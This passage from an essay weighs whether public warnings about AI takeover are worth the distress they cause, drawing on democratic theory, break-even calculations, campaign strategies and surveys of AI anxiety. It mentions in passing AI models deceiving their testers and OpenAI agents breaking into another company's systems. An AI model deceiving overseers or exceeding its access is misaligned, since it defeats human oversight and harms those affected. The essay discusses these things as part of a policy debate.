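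Dahl doesn't object to delegation as such. A good doctor knows better than you how to treat your illness, but she does not get to decide whether you undergo the treatment. He repeats an old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Expertise can't settle decisions that depend on values, as decisions about enormous risks usually do. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book on nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) compares two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill practically every American. The second makes war more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl thinks there can be no expert answer to such a choice. An alignment researcher can likewise tell Dana how a model might deceive its testers, but whether to accept a 2% chance of extinction for a chance to cure cancer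 is a question of values, on which Aaronson's opinion carries no more weight than hers.

Reactor safety also gives less support for leaving decisions to experts than it first appears to. Dahl cites John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. Kemeny said that during the inquiry he met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious and sometimes on fanaticism. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of a takeover, so leaving the matter to experts would still require someone to choose which experts to trust.

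These replies establish that citizens should keep the final say, but not that they need to know much about AI takeover. Dahl offers a better test for that in his book, which Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes at length. He argues that people who know too little to "understand the terms on which we can safely delegate authority" have *alienated* their authority rather than delegated it, which means that they have lost control of the decision while the outward forms of democracy remain.

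Reactor safety passes this test even though Dana knows very little about reactors. She knows that a reactor can melt down and spread radiation, that inspectors check for this, and that politicians who need her vote can change the rules. She may also know by now, as most Americans probably do, of the alleged danger of AI takeover. But the American government tests new models for safety only if the company agrees, so she can't have delegated her safety to its inspectors.

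The comparison with reactors therefore shows that a decision can be democratic even if most voters don't understand alignment or think about extinction. But for it to be democratic, citizens should still be able to find out easily that serious researchers fear a takeover, who is deciding what to do about it, and how to change that. Dana could learn this in ten minutes without losing any sleep.

Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee control of it, either. The atomic bomb was already widely known in 1953, when Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Three decades later, he thought a small group still held the power to decide. More recently, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren examined the secrecy around nuclear weapons and the power they concentrate in heads of government, and concluded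 that no existing idea of nuclear strategy makes the weapons compatible enough with democracy.

### How small an effect would repay the distress?

The argument from stakes doesn't depend on rights or democracy. PauseAI says that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million people. It also admits that the subject can cause stress and hopelessness, and compares grasping the danger to receiving a cancer diagnosis. The earlier calculation started from an assumed reduction in risk. One can also start from the distress and calculate how large a reduction would make up for it. In both cases, every input is invented except the world population of about eight billion.

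| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| People whom the warnings reach | 100 million |
| Share of them who suffer serious distress | 2% |
| Healthy life that each sufferer loses | 0.1 year, or about five weeks |
| People whom extinction would kill | 8 billion |
| Years that each would otherwise have lived | 40 |

The distress takes away 100 million × 0.02 × 0.1 = 200,000 healthy years. Extinction would take away 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years. The warnings would make up for the distress if they lowered the chance of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 320 billion, or about 6 in 10 million. If the chance started at 5%, they would have to lower it to 4.99994%.

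If the distress were a hundred times worse, the reduction in risk needed to outweigh it would still be only about 6 in 100,000. But the reduction can't be larger than the original risk, so if that risk were one in ten million, even eliminating it would not outweigh the distress.

No one could measure a change of 6 in 10 million, especially in a probability that experts place anywhere from almost zero to above a half. A supporter can reply by breaking the effect into steps. If the warnings had one chance in a thousand of producing a law that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9%, they would lower it by one in a million on average, which is more than enough. This is a reasonable way to think about rare events, and people reason similarly when they vote in large elections. But these new inputs are also invented, and a supporter can always find some that give the desired answer.

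Nobody can measure how public warnings affect the chance of extinction, so nobody can be sure that they reduce it. This seems to me the most serious objection to the calculation. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI grew out of similar ideals and distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Worry about who would build a dangerous technology helped to produce four companies racing to build it. If public warnings raised the chance of extinction by 6 in 10 million, they would do twice as much harm as they do through distress alone.

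A supporter can answer that those earlier worries moved engineers and rich investors, who could start a company, while the new warnings mostly reach people who can't do that but can vote for limits. I find this plausible, but it is a guess about politics. Frightened voters might also want their own country to build the AI before a rival does.

Another problem with this calculation is that, with 320 billion years at stake, it would justify frightening millions of people with a claim that a new particle accelerator will swallow the Earth, even if the claim had only a minute chance of being right. Counting future generations lowers the bar further. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Using that number instead of eight billion reduces the break-even probability to one in two trillion. Häggström calls arguments from the far future an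 impractical detour. He hesitates even over a one-in-a-million risk to people now alive, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss reminds him of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly sacrifice.

Hansson explains that such averages are odd because extinction happens at most once, so chance can't even out as it does over many road accidents. If compulsory seat belts lower a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people really will survive each year. With extinction, though, in almost every possible future the warnings counted in the average cause only distress, without affecting whether humanity survives.

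This is a good reason to distrust the exact threshold, but it doesn't favour silence. People who refuse to go by averages are often more cautious about disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone might reasonably accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, although the second risk causes fewer deaths on average. Such a person would accept a greater loss to avoid extinction than the sum justifies. Hubinger's warning also differs from the one about the accelerator in the evidence for it. The sum contains no evidence, so it can't replace the argument about whether a takeover is likely.

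The calculation also leaves out how the harms and benefits are distributed. At the break-even point, the 100 million people warned lose an average of about 17 hours of healthy life each and gain about 13 minutes from the lower chance of extinction. The rest of the benefit goes to the billions of people who never heard the warning. For the people warned to gain as much as they lose, the warnings would have to cut the risk by 1 in 20,000, which is eighty times the reduction needed to break even overall. Campaigners who object that AI companies gamble with strangers' lives are therefore also imposing a risk on strangers, though a far smaller one.

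## The case for governing AI without alarming the public about takeover

Governments could regulate AI strictly without alarming the public about a takeover. People who hold this view agree that AI needs rules, and many of them fear a takeover themselves, but they doubt that frightening people is the way to get good rules. Some would have experts persuade officials and AI companies directly. Others want a public campaign about harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children.

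### Leaving it to experts

In September 2025, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement against AI risk would probably do more harm than good. He thinks nobody yet knows which rules will keep working. A few years ago, campaigners might have demanded strict oversight of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time, which a rule based on training doesn't cover. A few specialists can drop an outdated demand within a week, but members of a movement may see the change as a betrayal. Members also can't check whether a new law has worked, because they can't observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way road-safety campaigners can count deaths.

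This is a good objection to a movement that demands particular technical rules. It is weaker against MIRI, which since 2023 has wanted governments to agree on a worldwide halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Leicht's own example of a successful movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, also had one large, simple demand.

Leicht expects that people angry about layoffs, inequality or big technology companies would soon take over the movement. He also fears that organisers would undermine the support they already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he says they did so because voters' opposition looked genuine. If donors had paid to stir it up, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. So Leicht also relies on public feeling about AI, but he doesn't want safety groups to manufacture it.

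Another worry is that once one American party adopts an issue, the other may oppose it on principle. A veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions writes in *The current AI strategic landscape* that "we’re in a lot of trouble" if AI safety becomes a fight between left and right, and thinks this is already happening. The widening gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls fits that fear, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused it. The gap may also have widened because Americans elected a Republican president who favours faster AI development, and many people take their opinions from their party.

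Experts who avoid publicity have to compete with lobbyists who also avoid it. A technology founder who is new to AI safety reports in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that AI companies and their allies held over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, and outnumbered every other voice by almost nine to one. Yet according to the same essay, a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team did this by talking about catastrophic risk, so experts who work privately with politicians don't have to be vague with them. Even with the parliamentarians' support, Britain's AI bill has stalled.

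### Could warnings speed up the race?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Sometimes a general idea is enough to create this risk. Once one country has shown that an atomic bomb is possible, others know that the effort can succeed. Drawing attention to a published fact can also be dangerous. If officials talk constantly about defending the country against viruses, an attacker choosing among a hundred weapons learns that viruses deserve a closer look.

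The same reasoning can apply to AI takeover. To explain how a takeover could happen, a campaigner has to describe how powerful a superintelligence would be, and a general might conclude that his country should build one first. The result could resemble what Bostrom describes with weapons, where a country already far ahead may gain little by inventing the next generation early, because rivals copy it and both sides end up with more destructive arms.

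It is doubtful that this matters much now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people more worried about extinction. Governments and companies rich enough to join the race have also had years to notice it. Trying to suppress the subject could make it more attractive. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, and made it a bestseller.

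The argument is also awkward for people who prefer to brief insiders. If talk of AI's power is dangerous, it is most dangerous in private briefings to officials and investors, who, unlike Dana, can join the race.

### How the warnings went public

Researchers at MIRI feared a takeover for some twenty years before they made warning the public a priority. Its chief executive recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked on the theory of the problem and tried to give the young research field a good start, mostly addressing people who might do technical work. Over the past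 decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits in the wider AI safety movement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought their main research programme had largely failed. In 2023 the public gave them more hope than the research did. Yudkowsky wrote an article in Time magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke out, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking attendees for their p(doom).

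MIRI published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024. The strategy was aimed mainly at policymakers. MIRI wanted the public to hear its warning chiefly because elected politicians try to please voters, and it left protests to other groups. It feared that legislators, who usually bargain, would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction into a useless compromise. It concluded that they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children".

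Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. MIRI replied that many organisations already did this, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that mild language would never motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. One person at MIRI disagreed in a note to the strategy update, and expected more from strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

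Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, later accused policy organisations of guarding their respectability while most politicians and laypeople had never heard of the danger. Alfour devised the plan behind ControlAI's approaches to lawmakers, but the group also pays for publicity through collaborations with creators, one of them titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

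Neither side had much evidence that its method worked. MIRI admitted that the effect of its articles and interviews was hard to measure, and no one can tell from 1.6 million views how many viewers understood the argument, lost sleep or wrote to a politician.

### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, agree with the campaigners that AI might cause human extinction and that governments won't act without public pressure. But they think talk of extinction creates very little pressure. People push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. By contrast, most parents can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

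This psychology comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that it explains how people respond to warnings about AI. They did test which messages people find most compelling, showing 1,063 Americans 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

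That is fairly good evidence about the order of the themes, but it doesn't show how many people any message would move. The method only compares messages with one another, so one of the 18 would come last even if all were inspiring. The respondents also chose between sentences in a survey and didn't have to do anything afterwards. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The warnings of September 2026, almost a year after the test, may also have made extinction feel less remote.

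A British experiment comes closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Job losses ranked first in the American test and well behind environmental harms in the British one, but extinction ranked last in both.

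The founder sees the same pattern outside surveys. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes a minute and a protest takes most of a day. But residents have organised against data centres in 49 states, which suggests that people will organise over a threat to their local water supply.

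It is much less clear whether years of warnings have failed to raise concern. Trippenbach and colleagues say that about 60% of people in various polls have been concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. The founder says that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, so at least one account must be mistaken or refer to a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news of suicides linked to chatbots. They concede that searches are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political action.

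### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Another reason some people prefer to focus on concrete harms is that they think talk of extinction draws attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that people should "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

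In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes ordinary readers less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

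Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, those who read about it should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
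|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
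| The same | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few large differences by chance.

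Of the seven results for immediate harms, six are positive, though only one of those is statistically clear. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, just misses significance at the usual 0.05 level. A repeat of that fall would have been a real sign of distraction, but the impact rating rose slightly in the larger third study. Every group in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

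These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes or biased software. But they can't show what years of such headlines do, and the participants were paid volunteers on a survey website. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high rating without choosing between them, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention, so critics who say it distracts governments could still be right.

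### Winning the wrong laws

If a campaign about children led Congress to bar under-18s from using AI companions, the law might do a great deal of good. But it wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems, because that incident didn't involve children talking to an AI. Leicht argues that popular movements face a related problem, because politicians can satisfy voters who want "AI regulation" with a law that does little about the gravest dangers, and then consider the matter closed.

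Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over particular harms will lead to wider rules, such as independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, which officials could later use against a takeover. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that a campaign could produce only age limits on chatbots.

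The founder's best example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. The government has since extended the law beyond the harm that inspired it, to cover AI chatbots. But that was a small step, since both social media and chatbots can show a child harmful content. Requiring a company to prove that it can control a model before building it would be a much larger step, and voters who were never told about takeover may see no reason for it.

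Leaving takeover out of the public message also raises a question of honesty. Dana might sign a petition about chatbots and later learn that its organisers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction. She could fairly feel used, even if every word she signed was true. MIRI claims that many people at other safety organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. Readers can't check this because MIRI names nobody, but the temptation is easy to understand. In *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a commenter calls "strategies on how not to be killed" the unsexiest thing to say in politics. Another replies that "it's still the thing I care about", even if the first commenter may be right.

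A campaign could honestly open with another reason for governing AI, as long as it also listed takeover openly among its reasons. Similarly, a man who wants a lower speed limit because he fears for his children may mention the noise first, and he misleads his neighbours only if he hides or denies his fear. Trippenbach and colleagues published their whole plan, and the founder objects to opening with extinction, not to mentioning it afterwards. It is unknown whether a campaign that included takeover would still attract as many people, because each of the 18 messages in the American test kept to a single theme.

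### Four questions that evidence can help to answer

Some of the disagreement between the people who want to warn the public, the people who want them to stop and the people in the middle is about values, such as how much consent matters. But they also disagree about four matters of fact:

1. Does worry about a takeover harm the people who have it? Newport thinks it damages the mental health of tens of millions. If nearly everyone who hears the warning feels uneasy for a minute and then makes dinner, there is much less reason to keep it from them.
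2. Does harm of this kind last? A bad month is a much smaller price for a warning than a lasting disorder.
3. Does public awareness change what governments and companies do? If it doesn't, experts may as well work quietly. If it does, working quietly could cost lives.
4. Does the manner of telling matter? Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description sets off harmful mental states that dry prose would leave alone. If Dana can learn the same facts from a calm explanation and sleep well afterwards, campaigners can inform her without frightening her.

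## Whether worry about AI takeover harms the general public's wellbeing

The evidence so far falls well short of what is needed to check Newport's claim that talk of AI doom damages the mental health of tens of millions of people. Much of it is about AI in general, and some of it measures only concern, not distress. To check the claim, researchers would have to measure the sleep, mood and work of people who fear a takeover, and compare the results with how the same people were doing before they heard the warnings, or with similar people who never heard them.

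### What therapists have seen

After Coxon's warning in September 2026, several American news outlets asked therapists whether their clients were bringing up AI. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, as saying that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her clinical lifetime. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who treat anxiety in Minnesota, said more of their clients were anxious about AI than before.

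The closest thing to a figure comes from a workshop in Oregon, where Rachel Wood, a therapist who teaches other therapists about AI, asked a group of psychologists whether their clients raised existential fears about AI. About half said yes, according to a New York Times article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic in October 2026.

The share of therapists who had clients with such fears doesn't show what share of clients had them. Wood would have heard the same answer whether half of the therapists in the room each had just one client with such fears or every client of theirs had them. If each therapist had 30 clients, the share of all clients with such fears would be under 2% in the first case and 50% in the second.

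Even an exact count of clients who raise this fear wouldn't show how common it is among the public. People in therapy are more likely than others to be anxious already, and therapists may have come to a workshop about AI because their clients kept mentioning it. Journalists writing about AI anxiety also look for therapists who have seen it. A client who raises the fear may discuss it only briefly and spend most of the session on other problems.

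The word "existential" is also ambiguous. Researchers who study AI use it for threats to humanity's survival, while therapists also use it for questions about death and the meaning of one's life. Wood said that her clients often grieve over how fast and irreversibly the world is changing, and ask what value they still have when AI does their work. In a Washington Post article retold in Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, described feeling a form of existential terror when she discovered that somebody could copy her face and voice so well that she herself might be fooled. Some of the psychologists who said yes in Oregon may have been thinking of clients with fears like these.

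Therapists who name a cause of anxiety about AI usually name work. Justin Matthews thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about the job market. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, published eight months before Coxon resigned, reported that the fear Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, heard most often was of becoming obsolete. The CBS report opened with the threat of extinction, but the two students it quoted were bothered by society's reliance on AI and the loss of privacy. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, likewise told the Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things, though she studies AI, not patients.

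These reports do show that warnings about AI can make a person miserable. The Times describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She compared it to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her whatever else she was doing. The worry probably spoiled those days for her.

Even in her case, the predictions were not the only thing upsetting her. She had also just learned that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. And she has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which she said makes her spiral into anxiety because her mind tells her that constant thinking will somehow keep her safe. Without the predictions, some other frightening news might have set off a similar spiral, which makes it harder to say how much of her suffering a quieter public debate would have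 prevented.

### A quarter of Americans

A survey can at least include people who aren't in therapy. The therapy company Thriveworks reports in its 2026 *Survey* that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. If that share holds for all adults, it is about 66 million people, well within Newport's "tens of millions".

But this figure includes everyone who named AI, whatever their reason. Thriveworks itself lists job security, privacy, climate change and the nuisance of customer service chatbots alongside existential dread. Someone can also name a source of anxiety without being harmed by it. And Thriveworks sells therapy, so it benefits when people see their unease as something to treat. An independent survey would be more convincing.

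Thriveworks also cites a study in *JAMA Network Open* that surveyed over 20,000 American adults. Those who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. This is not evidence about the effects of warnings, because someone who uses AI a lot may never have thought about takeover.

### What a score for AI anxiety means

Psychologists have questionnaires meant to do better than a single survey question. A psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviewed the research on them. The main one is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 7. It has four parts, or subscales:

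- *Learning* covers anxiety about having to understand and use AI.
- *Job replacement* covers the fear that AI will take over one's work.
- *Sociotechnical blindness* covers worries about people's dependence on AI systems and about AI pushing humans out.
- *AI configuration* covers fear of humanlike AI.

None of the four is about takeover. The last two come closest, but someone can score high on *AI configuration* because they find humanlike robots creepy, without expecting robots to take over.

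The total score can therefore rank people's fear of takeover in the wrong order. Suppose the four subscales count equally and Dana fears only for her bookkeeping job. She averages 7 on learning and job replacement and 2 on the other two subscales, so her overall average is 4.5. Her neighbour lies awake over human extinction but has a secure job and enjoys using AI. He averages 2 on learning and job replacement and 5 on the other two, so his overall average is 3.5. A researcher who used the total score to study fear of takeover would wrongly conclude that Dana had more of it.

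Jo describes another model of AI anxiety, by Li and Huang, that does include existential risk. It is one of eight kinds, along with anxiety about privacy, bias, jobs, learning, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and a lack of transparency. Researchers could test whether fear of existential risk goes along with depression or poor sleep if they published its scores separately, but not if they published only a combined score for all eight kinds.

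Jo regroups these anxieties into five kinds, one of which is "existential and catastrophic". Another has "loss of control" in its name. Here the phrase mostly means what people feel when their loan application or medical care depends on a system that nobody can explain to them, so readers who know it from debates about takeover may misunderstand it.

Older people and retirees had particularly high AI anxiety in the research Jo reviewed. Retirees have no jobs to lose, and Jo suspects they are less familiar with new technology and less confident about learning it. That would be a good reason to offer them a computer course, but not to stop researchers from talking about takeover.

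Li and Huang's work does help explain how people acquire these fears. They may have a bad experience with AI themselves, see it harm others, hear about its dangers, or feel a dread of the unknown that they can't trace to any experience. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover or watched one happen, so fear of it must come mainly from what people hear and imagine. Warnings almost certainly cause some of this fear, but it remains in dispute whether the fear seriously harms the people who have it.

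AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis, but Jo regards it as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems. According to the review, there is still limited evidence that AI anxiety causes psychiatric symptoms, and the field needs studies that follow people over time.

### The Saudi study of existential anxiety

The most alarming figures come from *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), an online survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, shared on social media between July and December 2023. The researchers reported that 96% of respondents had anxiety about death, 92.7% about meaninglessness and 87.7% about guilt, and warned of a possible "psychological pandemic".

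The study does not show this. Alkhalifah and colleagues took an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no items about existential anxiety in general and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. One item reads, in effect, that in terms of recent AI development, I often think about death and this causes me anxiety. No item mentions takeover, extinction or anything else that AI might do. Alkhalifah and colleagues describe the guilt as coming from humanity's role in creating a potentially apocalyptic AI, but they asked respondents only whether guilt often makes them anxious.

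A person who is afraid of dying could easily skip the awkward opening words and say yes, and the results suggest that many did. Nearly half of the sample, 143 people, said they were not aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. They scored 8.62 on average for existential anxiety, while those who had tried ChatGPT scored 8.65. If the questionnaire had measured anxiety about recent AI, people who were unaware of it should have scored much lower.

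Alkhalifah and colleagues could have tested this by omitting the opening words for half of the respondents. A difference between the halves would have been some evidence that AI mattered. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 96% would have been anxious about death anyway.

The answers also show signs of an error. The study excluded anyone who reported a history of mental illness, yet 87% of those who remained said they often felt anxious because they felt condemned, and 82% answered no to "I know life has meaning". Unless the sample was extraordinarily desperate, respondents may have misunderstood the questionnaire, which was in English, or somebody may have swapped the yes and no columns. If the columns were swapped, only about 10% of the sample often felt anxious about death, rather than 90%.

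The reported figures are also inconsistent. The answers to the 13 items imply an average score of about 9.6, but the group averages imply 8.8. In the text, people with 6 to 10 years of work or study are the most anxious, with a score of 9.86, but in the table they score 8.37, the lowest of any experience group. The claim that daily users of AI are less anxious is based on two people.

People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work scored 9.35 for existential anxiety, while those who strongly disagreed scored 5.85. That is a large difference, though only 26 people were in the second group. Existential anxiety was thus linked much more clearly to fear for one's job than to knowing about ChatGPT. But the study can't show whether job fears made people anxious or whether generally anxious people also fear for their jobs.

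### Does worry cause distress, or distress worry?

The same difficulty arises in a better study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, for which Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. They randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes first. They measured personality, self-esteem, social skills and loneliness, and asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most disagreed with that statement, according to Hedrih's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026). The survey is more than three years old, and the warnings of September 2026 may have changed some minds.

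Lonelier people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on the world, as did people high in neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel fear, sadness and other unpleasant emotions easily. People who were more agreeable, sociable and familiar with technology took a more favourable view. An unfavourable view of AI need not involve fear of takeover, since plenty of people dislike AI because it fills the internet with low-quality content. But if a later study found that the people who worried most about takeover were also the loneliest and most depressed, there would be at least three ways to explain this.

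Dana may have read about Hubinger's 10%, stopped sleeping, and lost interest in her friends. In that case, her worry made her lonely and depressed, and she might have been fine if nobody had told her. Or she may have become depressed after a divorce, spent her evenings alone with her phone, and found the gloomiest forecasts the most believable. Or she may have been fearful since childhood, and that fearfulness makes her worry about AI, quarrel with her friends, and sleep badly. In the last two cases, she would be about as unhappy if nobody had warned her, though she would not be worrying about AI.

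These explanations are compatible. Depression may make a warning more believable, and believing it may deepen the depression. Warnings would then do the most harm to people who are already unwell, as the case of the woman in New Hampshire suggests.

Neuroticism probably influences people's views of AI, rather than the reverse. Personality changes slowly, and ChatGPT had been out for only about seven months when Guingrich and Graziano ran their survey, so people's opinions of AI are unlikely to have changed their personalities by then. Loneliness can change much faster, so the direction of influence is less certain there.

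Researchers usually express the strength of such links as a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each perfectly predicts the other. Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from technology had a correlation of about 0.31 with symptoms of depression. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people (strictly, the *variance*) in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, which leaves 91% of the differences in depression symptoms unaccounted for.

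If worry about an AI takeover had nothing to do with depression, half of the people who worry more than the typical person would also be more depressed than the typical person. With a correlation of 0.3 and bell-shaped scores, that share would be about 60%, compared with about 40% among people who worry less. The link would be real and worth knowing about, but it would be hard to judge a person's mood from her views on AI.

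A third trait could easily produce a link of that size even if warnings had no effect. Suppose neuroticism had a correlation of 0.55 with both worry about AI and depression, and nothing else linked worry to depression. Worry and depression would then have a correlation of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3, even if worrying about AI never made anyone depressed. Researchers can check for this by testing whether, among equally neurotic people, those who worry more about AI are still more depressed. This comparison is fairer, but it only accounts for the traits that researchers measured.

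The Romanian study is about *technostress*, the strain of living with technology, such as having too many messages to answer or having to learn another program. A person can have a lot of technostress without believing that AI is dangerous, so the study doesn't bear directly on fear.

### Sixteen concerns about AI

More useful for judging the place of takeover among people's fears is a study by the website Clearer Thinking, which Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes. In October 2025, the researchers recruited 403 Americans online and asked how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. They then showed each person 16 possible concerns in random order, with five answers to choose from, scored from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From most to least concerning, the order was:

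| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | 9 | AI plagiarising human work |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
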